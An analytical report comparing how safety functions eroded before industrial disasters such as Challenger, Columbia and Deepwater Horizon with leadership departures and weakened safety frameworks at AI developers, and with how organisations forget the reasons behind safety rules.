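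Operators then overfilled a tower while restarting a unit with faulty instruments. Poor training and maintenance make the link fairly direct. But a separate panel led by former secretary of state James Baker didn't find enough evidence to establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money. The panel put more emphasis on BP's habit of judging safety by injury rates, which can be low at a refinery that prevents falls and burns but is still close to an explosion.

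BP's next disaster came in April 2010, when one of its wells in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and 11 people died on the Deepwater Horizon rig. Shortly before, BP had moved the well's engineers from under the manager in charge of drilling to separate engineering managers. This gave the engineers more independence, which should have helped, but investigators for the presidential commission on the spill found that people were unsure who was responsible for what. Days before the blowout, the drilling manager complained to his boss that last-minute changes were causing chaos. The crew's worst mistake was misreading a pressure test, and it is hard to say how much the new structure contributed to that.

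Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to people who worked for Boeing, and since 2009 Boeing had chosen those people itself.

A House of Representatives committee investigating the Boeing 737 MAX crashes found a 2016 survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees who replied reported undue pressure. Some employees also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a software fault in a simulator, and did not tell the FAA. Boeing's engineers reported mainly to business managers until after the crashes, when the company's board had them report to the chief engineer.

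### How the safety functions failed

The table lists the main changes and how long before the accident they happened.

| Disaster | Change to the safety function | Time before the accident | How it contributed, according to investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Crew panel merged away; fewer problem reports; fewer safety staff | About five years; three years; gradual | Nobody spotted the trend in O-ring damage |
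| Columbia | Management returned to Johnson; staff cuts; debris analysis moved | Seven years; up to ten years; months | New analysts misread a model; worries didn't reach managers |
| Nimrod | Chief engineer abolished; inspectorate merged; senior officer removed | Six years; four years; one year | A distracted team missed a fire hazard |
| Texas City | Central safety work dispersed; costs and training cut | Up to six years | Operators were badly trained and equipment was in poor repair |
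| Deepwater Horizon | Engineers moved to separate managers | Weeks | Responsibilities were unclear |
| 737 MAX | Boeing chose the staff who certified its aircraft | Nine years | Safety information stayed inside Boeing |

Safety functions lost independence in most of these cases, but restoring it is not enough. Columbia's safety staff had a headquarters office that didn't exist before Challenger, yet they still knew too little to challenge anyone. Deepwater Horizon is an even harder case for reformers because BP was making its engineers more independent at the time, and a reorganization can cause confusion even if the new structure is better.

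The handover of the debris model is the best example of lost expertise because the Board could connect it to a particular mistake. NASA had identified the risk. The experienced engineers were still at Boeing and would presumably have helped if asked, but the Houston team didn't realize that it needed help. A company that reassigns its safety staff can still use what they know, but only if their successors realize when they need help.

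Unclear responsibility for safety did the most damage at the Ministry of Defence. By 2005, its own safety center was calling its airworthiness system "confusing and seemingly dysfunctional". Haddon-Cave wrote that responsibility for risk had spread so widely that it left "everyone involved but no-one responsible". Elon Musk presented the same arrangement as an advantage when he replied to criticism of xAI by saying that everyone's job is safety.

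Warnings failed for different reasons. At NASA, a rule change kept problem reports from reaching program managers before Challenger, and rank and distance kept emails from reaching the mission's managers before Columbia. A better reporting channel would have solved NASA's problem but not the RAF's, because the warning before the Nimrod disaster did reach senior officers. In 1998, a review team told them that fewer people were trying to do the same work, with "all the attendant hazards". Officials dismissed the report as emotive gossip from the crew room.

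### The hindsight problem

Accident investigators know which part failed, so they can pick the relevant warning out of thousands of documents. The people who received that warning had to judge it alongside many others about parts that never failed. Marshall's reliability director said the O-ring data jumped off the page, but he said this after the accident, when he knew which data to look at.

The investigators made allowances for hindsight. The Rogers Commission excused an outside advisory panel that had never examined the booster joints, because no panel could find every problem that seemed likely "in hindsight". Haddon-Cave declined to blame the officers directly above Baber, partly because audits in 2004 and 2005 had praised the safety management of Baber's team.

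Predictions made before an accident are better evidence than explanations made afterward because they don't benefit from hindsight. The 1998 report on the Nimrod, O'Connor's objection in 1996 and the October 2002 assessment of Boeing's move each identified a weakness that investigators later found to be important. But there were optimistic predictions too. In 1995, an advisory committee called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended a smaller safety organization. NASA's safety advisory panel replied that this "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps".

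The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that the same panel reviewed NASA's new contracting arrangements the following year and found that they had not created unacceptable risks. This later finding makes the panel look complacent, while its earlier report makes it look farsighted. A fair test of such warnings would need all those made about safety cuts in those years, including the ones that turned out to be wrong, and nobody has compiled them.

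No one has counted the similar reorganizations that did no harm. Many organizations must have cut safety staff, merged inspection teams or moved technical work to another city without an accident, but these cases don't get a public inquiry. The six disasters don't show whether such changes lead to disaster one time in three, which would mean companies should hardly ever make them, or one time in ten thousand, which would mean other risks deserve more attention.

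The shuttle's record shows how hard it is to judge the effect of safety cuts from accident counts. The shuttle flew 24 missions safely before Challenger and 87 between Challenger and Columbia. By this measure it did much better after the 1986 reforms, even though many of the 87 flights took place after NASA had started to undo them. But a single accident at a different time would have changed the comparison completely. A program can fly successfully for years after its safety functions are weakened, which is one reason its managers keep believing that the cuts were harmless.

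The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also examined successful safety programs. The US Navy's reactor program had operated for more than 5,500 reactor years without a reactor accident, and technical staff who were not responsible for costs or schedules controlled its safety rules. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit, independently checks Air Force launches, which failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

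This is useful evidence that strong, independent checks can work for decades, but weaker evidence that the checks caused the organizations' good records, because the Board chose the organizations for those records. The Navy also trains its people intensively and protects its submarine safety program from budget pressure, and the Air Force and commercial launches may have differed in other ways.

Later inquiries also borrowed from earlier ones. The Columbia investigators compared their findings with those on Challenger, and Haddon-Cave later compared the Nimrod with Columbia. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* lists the twelve parallels he drew, including cuts in staff, a "can do" attitude and a torrent of changes. The parallels may well be real, but someone who has just read a report about budget cuts and a weak safety office will look for both. The agreement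 between the three inquiries is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion independently.

The Columbia investigators also offered a rival explanation, arguing that an organization's culture, its shared habits and assumptions, can survive reorganizations and "the reassignment of key personnel". After Challenger, NASA appointed new directors at three of its centers, but many of the old habits returned. If culture matters that much, outsiders may learn less about an organization's safety from departures than from the attitudes of the people who stay.

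### How far this applies to AI developers

NASA and the Ministry of Defence largely regulated themselves. They wrote the rules, judged whether they had met them and could grant themselves exceptions. In this respect, NASA resembles OpenAI or Anthropic, which write their own safety policies, more than BP does. By 2003, the shuttle had 4,222 components or hazards in the most serious categories, where a failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew. NASA had issued waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers hadn't been reviewed in ten years.

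NASA's practice had also changed more than its written policy, as xAI's may have. When Columbia was lost, NASA still had a policy that safety staff should be independent, but the number of safety staff, their source of funding and their expertise had changed. AI developers publish very little about any of these.

The biggest difference from AI development is in measurement. Before one shuttle flight, engineers calculated that hot gas would erode no more than 0.070 inches of a main O-ring in the booster's nozzle joint. It eroded 0.171 inches, so anyone comparing the two numbers could see that something was wrong. OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" a risk has no such number, and Anthropic has struggled to define when AI has doubled the pace of research. An AI developer could drift from safe practice without anyone seeing it in an obvious measurement, and investigators would later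 have more trouble proving that it happened.

NASA's managers grew complacent and cut back on safety because they thought the shuttle had become routine. AI developers, by contrast, say their models are becoming more dangerous and have added some safeguards as a result. Schedule pressure is a closer parallel. Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia investigation, told PBS that the shuttle program had come to emphasize "cost and schedule and things like that". Similar pressure reportedly limited OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face breach.

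Most of the important changes at NASA, the RAF and Texas City came at least a year before the accident, and several came five or more years before. The handover of the debris model went wrong within months, but only because a foam strike happened to occur on the first mission the new team handled alone. OpenAI reportedly divided up its preparedness work in July 2026, and Google's decision to move its AI Responsibility team became public in August. If those changes are harmful, there may be no sign of it yet.

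A more specific risk for OpenAI's plan to use safety cases is that a system can have an independently assessed safety case and still fail. The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, a contractor to help write it and an independent adviser to assess it. In September 2005, a year before the aircraft caught fire, an audit found that most of the Nimrod team's work adequately met its safety and airworthiness requirements.

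## Do departures cause weaker commitments, or follow from them?

Public evidence doesn't establish that any departure caused an AI developer to weaken its safety framework. Somebody involved in safety left, moved or arrived in the six months before nearly every revision at OpenAI and Anthropic, but such changes are so frequent that this would usually happen by chance. The clearest link between a person and a weaker commitment involves Holden Karnofsky's arrival at Anthropic rather than a departure. Commercial pressure probably explains more than any one person does, but it is also the hardest explanation to disprove.

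### Leadership changes and the revisions after them

The table lists changes that happened in a known month after the company published its first framework. It includes some well-known departures of researchers who had no formal role in the framework. People had power over the text if they could draft it, formally propose changes or vote on them. "Mostly weaker" means more of the main clauses were weakened than strengthened. A plus sign means the company had published no revision by December 5, 2026.

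| Date | Change | Next revision | Lag in months | Direction | Power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | OpenAI dismisses Leopold Aschenbrenner | Version 2, April 2025 | 12 | Mostly weaker | No |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave OpenAI | Version 2 | 11 | Mostly weaker | No |
| July 2024 | OpenAI moves Aleksander Madry to other work | Version 2 | 9 | Mostly weaker | Yes |
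| August 2024 | John Schulman leaves OpenAI | Version 2 | 8 | Mostly weaker | Advice only |
| September 2024 | OpenAI re-forms its safety committee without Sam Altman | Version 2 | 7 | Mostly weaker | Advice only |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage leaves OpenAI | Version 2 | 6 | Mostly weaker | No |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng leaves OpenAI | Version 2 | 5 | Mostly weaker | Probably |
| February 2025 | Sandhini Agarwal takes over OpenAI's advisory group | Version 2 | 2 | Mostly weaker | Advice only |
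| March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela leaves preparedness at OpenAI | Version 2 | Under 1 | Mostly weaker | Yes |
| February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro becomes OpenAI's Head of Preparedness | None yet | 10+ | – | Probably |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke announces his exit from OpenAI | None yet | 4+ | – | Probably |
| July 2026 | Scandinaro reportedly moves to other work | None yet | 4+ | – | Probably |
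| October 2026 | News breaks that OpenAI has fired three safety researchers | None yet | 2+ | – | No |
| October 2024 | Jared Kaplan replaces Sam McCandlish as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | 2.0, October 2024 | 0 | Mostly weaker | Yes |
| January 2025 | Karnofsky joins Anthropic | 2.1, March 2025 | Under 3 | Mixed | Yes |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins Anthropic's Trust | 3.0, February 2026 | 1 | Mixed | Advice only |
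| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | 3.0 | Under 1 | Mixed | No |
| May 2026 | Jay Kreps leaves Anthropic's board | 3.3 or 3.4 | 0 to 2 | Unclear | Yes |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | None yet | 2+ | – | No |
| August 2026 | Demis Hassabis steps down as head of Google DeepMind | None yet | 4+ | – | Probably |
| August 2026 | News breaks that Helen King's team will leave DeepMind | None yet | 3+ | – | Yes |
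| Mid-2025 | Alexandr Wang takes over Meta's AI work | April 2026 | About 9 | Stronger | Unclear |
| February 2026 | Jimmy Ba and Norman Mu announce their exits from xAI | June 2026 | 5 | Slightly weaker | Probably |

Nine of the OpenAI rows lead to the same revision, so they amount to one observation of a weaker framework, not nine.

Because the table is organized by personnel change, it also omits revisions that no known personnel change preceded. The five companies have published sixteen revisions. Ten came on the same day as a listed personnel change or within six months after one. Five did not: Google's three, Meta's one, and xAI's in August 2025. The sixteenth, xAI's December 2025 revision, can't be classified because the timing of the exits before it is too uncertain. Not all of the ten weakened commitments, since Anthropic's version 3.2 only added checks.

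The lags are less informative than they look because a company may work on a revision for months before publishing it. OpenAI says Candela helped prepare version 2 before he moved, so he may have moved because that work was done.

### Five explanations

Each explanation makes predictions about who knew what and when.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Removing a defender permits weakening | Work on the new wording starts after the exit, and the person had defended the clause that weakened |
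| Staff leave because they see it coming | Drafting starts before the exit, and the people leaving know about it |
| One pressure causes both | Companies weaken rules when deadlines or rivals press, with or without exits, and other departments lose people too |
| A new leader arrives to rewrite | The newcomer already held the new view, and drafting starts after the arrival |
| Coincidence | Leadership changes are as common before any other date as before a revision |

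Coincidence is the easiest explanation to quantify. If notable leadership changes occur at random at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of at least one in the six months before any given policy revision is 1 − exp(−*r*/2). This is 63% at two changes a year and 78% at three.

If policy changes occur at an average rate of two a year, there is about a 63% chance of finding one by coincidence in the period checked before a departure. Even if the causal explanation made a prior change certain, finding one would be only about 1.6 times as likely under that explanation as under coincidence. Someone who had given the causal explanation a 25% chance should raise that to about 35%.

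OpenAI's actual rate is higher, at 4.4 changes a year (the table has thirteen in just under three years). At that rate, the chance of a change in the previous six months is 89%, and seeing one favors the causal explanation by only 1.1 to 1. Anthropic had six changes in a little over three years, which gives a 61% chance. Counting only people at OpenAI who had, or probably had, power over the text leaves six changes, or about two a year, and brings the ratio back to roughly 1.6 to 1. If some changes never became public, the true rates must be higher still.

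The six-month window leaves out Madry's move, which may be the most important in the table. Extending the window to nine months includes the move but raises the chance of a coincidence at OpenAI to 96%.

The formula also assumes that each change is independent of the others, but exits cluster. OpenAI had seven of its changes between April and November 2024, then none from April 2025 through January 2026. One exit can lead to another, as when Weng took on part of Madry's job and then left herself. Clustering creates longer quiet periods, so a change just before a revision becomes somewhat more informative. If changes always came in pairs, for instance, two changes a year would mean one pair a year, and the chance would fall from 63% to 39%. But the second change in each pair would add almost no evidence beyond the first.

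Counting the days directly avoids this assumption. Between mid-June 2024 and December 5, 2026, about 85% of days at OpenAI fell within six months after a leadership change listed in the table, so a revision published on a randomly chosen day would very likely have followed one.

Rarer kinds of departure would be much better evidence. Suppose someone known to have fought for a particular clause leaves a company once every five years. The chance of such a departure in the six months before a revision is about 10%, so seeing one before that clause disappeared would favor the view that departures cause weaker commitments by up to 10 to 1. Many of the people in the table cared about safety, but none had publicly defended a specific clause that their company weakened soon after they left.

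### Did removing a defender clear the way?

Madry's move is the closest case to a departure causing a weaker commitment, because his team maintained OpenAI's framework and version 2 dropped the persuasion category after he had moved. If the drafts show that he wanted to keep the category and that the plan to drop it was made after July 2024, his removal probably contributed to the change.

Nobody has published evidence that departures cause weaker commitments or follow from them. Google dropped its fixed testing schedule while people who had launched it were still working on the framework, so a company can evidently weaken a policy without removing the people who wrote it.

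OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 also fits this explanation poorly, because it tightened its monitoring and paused some training within weeks of Heidecke's exit and the reported breakup of the preparedness team. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the Hugging Face breach wasn't its only reason and that more capable models needed stricter standards in general. Losing safety leaders could still weaken commitments if the breach was alarming enough to outweigh the loss of any leader. The Next Web suggested another possibility, that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them, and that specialists may do better working alongside the engineers.

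### Did people leave because they saw it coming?

Sharma resigned two weeks before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, which is the most suggestive timing of any departure. Karnofsky had been pressing for the rewrite for about a year, so Sharma, as a senior safety researcher, could well have known about it. In February, Anthropic also gave its staff a new policy on reporting breaches of the RSP, written to match version 3.0. If staff received it early in the month, people beyond those drafting the rewrite already knew about it.

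The pause commitment was a promise that might keep people at a company. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person wrote that people had made career decisions because of the commitment. Karnofsky replied that this was probably partly true, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what, or who had relied on it.

Nobody in the table has said they left because of a coming revision. Sharma might have felt unable to reveal unpublished plans, but that reason for silence mostly disappeared once version 3.0 came out.

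If weaker commitments cause people to leave, some should also leave soon after a revision is published. But the next OpenAI exit listed in the table after version 2 was Heidecke's, 15 months later. Coxon left Anthropic about seven months after version 3.0, and he criticized the whole industry. Less prominent staff may have left unreported, but the public record gives little support to the idea that weaker commitments cause departures.

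### Did one pressure cause both?

Anthropic told Business Insider that it had dropped its pause commitment because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to the Indian news site Firstpost. Deadlines are another possible explanation, since Anthropic relaxed several rules just as they were becoming hard to meet.

Money may be another pressure. One commenter on Karnofsky's post was astonished at how little the discussion had said about the fortunes Anthropic's leaders stood to make when the company went public. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, and The Next Web reported that Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business. It also cited Business Insider's count of twelve executives who had left by mid-August 2026. Turnover was not confined to safety, since those twelve included the chief revenue officer and a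 former chief operating officer.

However, pressure explains Anthropic's weaker rules better than it explains departures, since Kaplan apparently stayed in his post throughout the two years in which the company changed its policy most. Pressure explains the departures at xAI better, because they coincided with a merger and a reorganization, but the known change to xAI's framework after the departures was tiny.

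This explanation also risks being unfalsifiable, because AI developers are always under competitive pressure and someone can cite it after any revision. OpenAI was under the same pressure when it slowed down Astra, as was Google when it added its manipulation threshold. A fair test would specify the pressure in advance, for example by listing the dates when expensive safeguards fall due, and then check whether companies loosen their rules more often around those dates than at other times. The Anthropic cases would fit that pattern, but they are also the cases that suggested it.

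### Did a new leader arrive to rewrite the policy?

Karnofsky's role in version 3.0 is the best-documented link between a person and a policy revision. Critics agree with him about the basic facts. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky advocated the changes and had not been at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

He seems to have arrived with a looser idea of what a commitment was. In an earlier report on if-then commitments, he suggested escape clauses that would let a company stop following its rules if a competitor that ignored such rules was close to building better models. He told commenters that he had never expected a new kind of policy to change only in its details.

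Other people at Anthropic apparently saw it differently. One commenter recalled more than a dozen times when employees had described the RSP as binding the company to the mast. Another participant found Karnofsky's own comments consistent over time. These are recollections from people in a heated argument, but they fit the prediction that the newcomer's view differed from the one he found at Anthropic.

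It is less clear that Anthropic hired him to make this change. The company made the RSP his main focus, but nobody has published a hiring brief, and he may have persuaded his colleagues after he arrived, which was more than a year before version 3.0. Anthropic had widened its escape clause in version 2.0, before he joined full time, so his views were not entirely new to the company.

New leaders elsewhere didn't produce the same result. After Wang took over Meta's AI work, the company published a framework that it called more rigorous, and OpenAI didn't revise its framework during Scandinaro's reported five months in charge of preparedness. A new leader may affect a policy a great deal, but the direction of the change depends on what that leader believes and what the company wants.

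### What banks add

Researchers can measure whether people who check risks make a difference at banks, because many banks publish comparable figures every year. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 large US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

The researchers built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was in each year from 1994 to 2009. Four of its six parts concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance and whether that committee met more often than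 average.

They compared this index with tail risk, which they defined as the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. When they compared each company with itself over time, a rise of one standard deviation in the index (a fairly typical difference) went with 13.2% lower tail risk the next year. From the average tail risk of 4.7%, that would be a fall to about 4.1%.

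Companies with stronger risk management in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, and a one-standard-deviation rise in the risk management index was associated with about 11% lower tail risk. In an earlier study that Ellul and Yerramilli cite, Keys and colleagues found fewer defaults on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay.

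However, cautious companies might both take fewer risks and give their risk officers more power, so an officer's departure could result from a bolder strategy rather than cause the losses. This is the common-pressure explanation applied to banking, and the researchers found some support for it. Companies that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they didn't strengthen it more than others did.

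To separate the effect of risk management from that of company culture, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each company's risk management index after 2000 from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. They assumed that these peers' decisions wouldn't affect the company's later risk in any other way. The index was still linked to tail risk. But companies of similar size may have faced the same new opportunities after Congress loosened banking law in 1999, so the assumption could be wrong. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded only that changing attitudes to risk couldn't explain the whole result, and that both explanations were probably important.

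One part of the mechanism also lacks clear support. Companies with stronger risk management appeared to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the center of the crisis, but that link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest companies.

When the researchers compared each company with itself over time, the combined index had a significant link with tail risk, but the officer's relative pay and the board committee's quality did not when taken separately. In the crisis years, lower tail risk seemed to come mainly from better board oversight. These results don't show that a single powerful officer is enough. For AI developers, they suggest looking at the whole arrangement, including whether directors understand the subject and meet often, before concluding much from the loss of one executive.

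The study measured the standing of risk officers, not what happened after they left. It therefore supports the idea that a strong safety function can reduce danger, but it doesn't show how much danger a departure adds. It also used daily share prices, while AI developers publish no comparable measure of catastrophic risk.

### Records that could settle it

Dated drafts would be the most useful evidence. If OpenAI's drafts still treated persuasion as a main category when Madry moved in July 2024 and dropped it afterward, the removal explanation would be much stronger. If Madry had already dropped it by then, that explanation would fail for the best-known clause in version 2.

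Investigators couldn't tell what Madry thought from drafts alone, so they would also need dated objections. An unanswered memo from him defending the category would be strong evidence, especially if nobody repeated his argument after he moved. A memo from him proposing to remove it would be just as informative.

Minutes of the meetings where leaders approved a revision could help identify pressure, such as a safeguard that wouldn't be ready in time or a rival about to release a model. At Anthropic, minutes and hiring records from late 2024 could also show whether leaders already wanted to abandon the pause commitment before Karnofsky joined. But people who write minutes can be tactful, and they know that a court might read what they write.

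Exit interviews recorded before a company announced a change to its safety policy would test whether people left because they saw the change coming. Later interviews could reflect what people had learned since leaving. Many people are also polite when they leave, so an interview that doesn't mention the policy is weak evidence that it played no part in their decision.

OpenAI's next rewrite offers a better test than version 2 did, because outsiders know work on it had begun by August 18, 2026. By then, Heidecke had announced his exit and Scandinaro had reportedly changed jobs. The dismissal of the three researchers became public six weeks later. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for an outside evaluator. If the August drafts gave outside evaluators strong rights and the final version doesn't, the dismissals will be a serious possible cause. If the drafts already lacked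 those rights, the dismissals can't have removed them. Constantin reported that outside organizations would be involved in the revision, so someone outside OpenAI may be able to compare the drafts with the final version.

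## How does a company forget what a safety rule was for?

A company has forgotten what a safety rule was for when nobody who can change the rule knows which danger it was meant to prevent. This can happen while the rule is still in force and everyone follows it. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in 2026, though its staff had defended it in 2023, but this does not seem to be a case of forgetting. Holden Karnofsky, who led the change, had helped invent this kind of policy, and he says that getting one company to pause alone was never the main point.

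### Where companies keep their reasons

Institutional memory is what an organization retains about why it does things. Walsh and Ungson's *Organizational Memory* (1991) lists five places inside an organization that can hold it. *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?* calls that paper the seminal work on the subject. The examples in the table are invented.

| Place | Meaning | What it might hold about a safety rule |
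|---|---|---|
| Individuals | What people remember | An engineer recalls the test result behind a number |
| Culture | Shared ways of seeing problems | Staff find it embarrassing to miss a safety target |
| Transformations | Procedures for getting work done | A release checklist includes the test |
| Structures | Roles and reporting lines | An officer has to approve the release |
| Ecology | The physical workplace | Engineers run risky tests in a room with no internet connection |

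Walsh and Ungson also counted sources outside the organization, such as former employees. *Technology Is Not Enough* starts from the same five places and also covers electronic information stores, which probably hold much of an AI developer's memory today.

Most of these companies are better at preserving a rule than the reason for it. A test can stay on a checklist for years after everyone has forgotten why it is there. The reason is more likely to be in someone's memory or an old message, either of which may be outside the company. Anthropic modeled its first policy on work by Paul Christiano and METR, then called ARC Evals, and thanked METR for substantial advice. Some of the reasoning behind that policy is therefore remembered by people at METR and by Christiano, who now helps to oversee safety at OpenAI.

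"Memory" is also a misleading metaphor in one respect, because a company is made up of people who can remember the same decision accurately but have supported it for different reasons.

### How the reason disappears

In a hypothetical example, a company requires outside testers to spend 100 hours trying to get past a model's misuse filter before release. It chose 100 hours because testers usually broke its early filters on the third or fourth day.

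1. The engineer who ran those early tests moves to another team. The policy contains the number but not the finding.
2. For a year or two nothing changes. The company hires a tester for each release and follows the rule.
3. A new manager takes over. She has never seen a filter fail on the fourth day, so 100 hours looks like a round number that somebody picked.
4. The cost of the rule comes up at every release, as an invoice and a delay of two and a half weeks. The benefit is much harder to see, because engineers fix the filters that testers break, and the attacks those filters would have let through never happen.
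5. To save time, the manager has ten testers work for ten hours each. This still adds up to 100 hours, but no tester gets as far as the third day.
6. The testers stop finding problems. A year later, someone proposes cutting the requirement to ten hours because the last five rounds found nothing.

Nobody in this example is careless or dishonest. Most of the protection disappears at the fifth step, before the text changes, so an outsider comparing versions of the policy would notice only the later cut. The engineer still works at the company and could have explained the number in a few minutes, but the manager didn't know there was anything to ask. NASA's new debris analysts had the same problem before the loss of Columbia.

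### How fast organizations forget

The best-known measurement of forgetting comes from the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, during the Second World War. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Argote, Beckman and Epple studied how the yards became more productive with experience. They found that experience from recent ships raised a yard's current productivity much more than experience from older ones. If the yards had forgotten nothing, both would have helped equally.

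They treated a yard's knowledge as a stock that shrinks each month and grows with new production:

*K*(this month) = λ × *K*(last month) + output this month

Here *K* is the stock of knowledge and λ is the share that survives from one month to the next. They estimated λ at about 0.75, a loss of 25% a month. A busy yard would keep replacing the knowledge it lost, but if a yard with 100 units of knowledge stopped building ships, it would have 75 units after one month, 42 after three, 18 after six and 3 after a year.

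That figure is probably too high. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) reexamined the Liberty ships with new data and estimated that shipyards lost roughly 4% to 6% of their knowledge a month. At that rate, about half or slightly more would remain after a year without production.

Argote, Beckman and Epple also checked whether shipyards forgot more when more workers joined and left, and found no significant effect. This counts against the idea that knowledge mainly leaves with people. One likely explanation is that the shipyards had divided the work into simple, standard jobs that newcomers could learn quickly, with much of the knowledge held in procedures and equipment. But only two or three people may know the reason for a safety rule, so one departure could matter far more.

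The shipyard rates don't apply to a safety policy. The researchers inferred knowledge from productivity, whereas a person either knows why a clause exists or doesn't, and may remember the reason for decades. At a loss of 25% a month, only about one part in 4,000 of the original knowledge behind Anthropic's policy would have survived the 29 months from version 1.0 to version 3.0, yet Karnofsky could still describe his original goals at length.

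A second study, *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), is closer to safety work. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler examined serious errors at drug companies. A serious error led a company to focus on safety and learn from what had gone wrong, but over time the company shifted its attention back to other goals, such as innovation, and began to forget. This can happen even if nobody leaves. If AI developers behave similarly, the monitoring rules that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach will be hardest to defend in a few years, when the breach no longer worries anyone.

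### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised in bold type that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Other passages suggest that the company took this promise seriously. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and called its next set of security and testing requirements "difficult, binding constraints". In a footnote, it rejected the argument that a dangerous model becomes acceptable when other companies' models are dangerous too.

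Anthropic also wrote that the policy would evolve, though it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a safety level. It limited the escape clause to extreme emergencies. Even then, it would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

METR published its own introduction to such policies a week later and suggested a broader exception. According to the passage Karnofsky quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a company could continue in some scenarios if it thought other developers posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. The two versions differed on whether the risk from an ordinary competitor could justify setting aside the promise. Anthropic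 moved much closer to METR's version in October 2024.

Some Anthropic employees described the policy to outsiders in stronger terms than either document supports. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees said the policy would hold the company to its commitments even when it was tempted to break them. He also says employees told him that Anthropic was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and would pause if it couldn't achieve it. When he replied that this was unachievable and that Anthropic would end up changing the requirement, he says, many of them told him to defer to the company's security chief.

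Those conversations were private, but in one public exchange a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause", for how long, or what would let it resume. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the bold sentence and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Mowshowitz reprinted the exchange in 2026 as evidence that Anthropic had broken a promise.

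Hubinger said he had answered a narrower question. The critic had called the conditions unclear, and Hubinger had pointed out that they were in the text, but he hadn't said the text would never change. He added that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by becoming regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely, so people should expect less of them.

Habryka replied with an analogy in which a user asks whether a website will pass on private messages, and the owner answers that the privacy policy clearly rules it out. A week later the owner changes the policy, as its small print allows, and passes on the messages. The owner had described the policy accurately, but the user had asked what would happen to the messages.

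Habryka's argument is stronger, because the critic's word "actually" makes the question one about Anthropic's behavior. But Hubinger seems to have believed what he said. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause at some point, and Habryka set up a prediction market on it. Hubinger's prediction is better evidence of his beliefs than anything he could write now, because he made it before the policy changed.

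Habryka called Anthropic's old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought dropping it was right, but said that people who break promises should still be held accountable.

### Karnofsky's account of the purpose

Karnofsky lists three original goals for these policies: to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal" and that many critics at the time wrongly assumed it was.

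He wrote this while defending a policy without a pause commitment, so his memory may be biased toward his argument. But his earlier writing mostly supports his account, and even Habryka found him consistent. He had suggested escape clauses, and he argued in 2023 that agreement on pausing under certain conditions would make good regulation easier to achieve.

His account could fit with the bold sentence if the pause was a threat meant to make people work harder. A teacher who takes marks off late essays wants them on time and would be happy never to use the penalty. One commenter suggested that Karnofsky might have seen the pause commitment this way, as worth writing down for its effect on the company even if pausing alone would be a bad idea. This is a guess about his motives, but it shows how someone who wanted a real pause and someone who only wanted the security team to hurry could agree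 on the wording without agreeing on its purpose.

Reading the policy as a threat has a weakness, because a penalty works only if people believe it will be imposed. Karnofsky responds that the policy got most of its force from having a public goal that leadership supported, and much less from the possibility of a pause.

Karnofsky also had a reservation that readers of the policy couldn't have known about. He thought that security against state-backed thieves was unachievable if very powerful AI arrived soon, but he supported it as a goal because he expected companies to object to anything they couldn't do. If Habryka is right, Anthropic's employees were relying on their security chief. In March 2025, a month after Karnofsky began pressing for the rewrite, Anthropic still described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Anthropic may never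 have recorded Karnofsky's reservation, so this may not be a case of forgetting.

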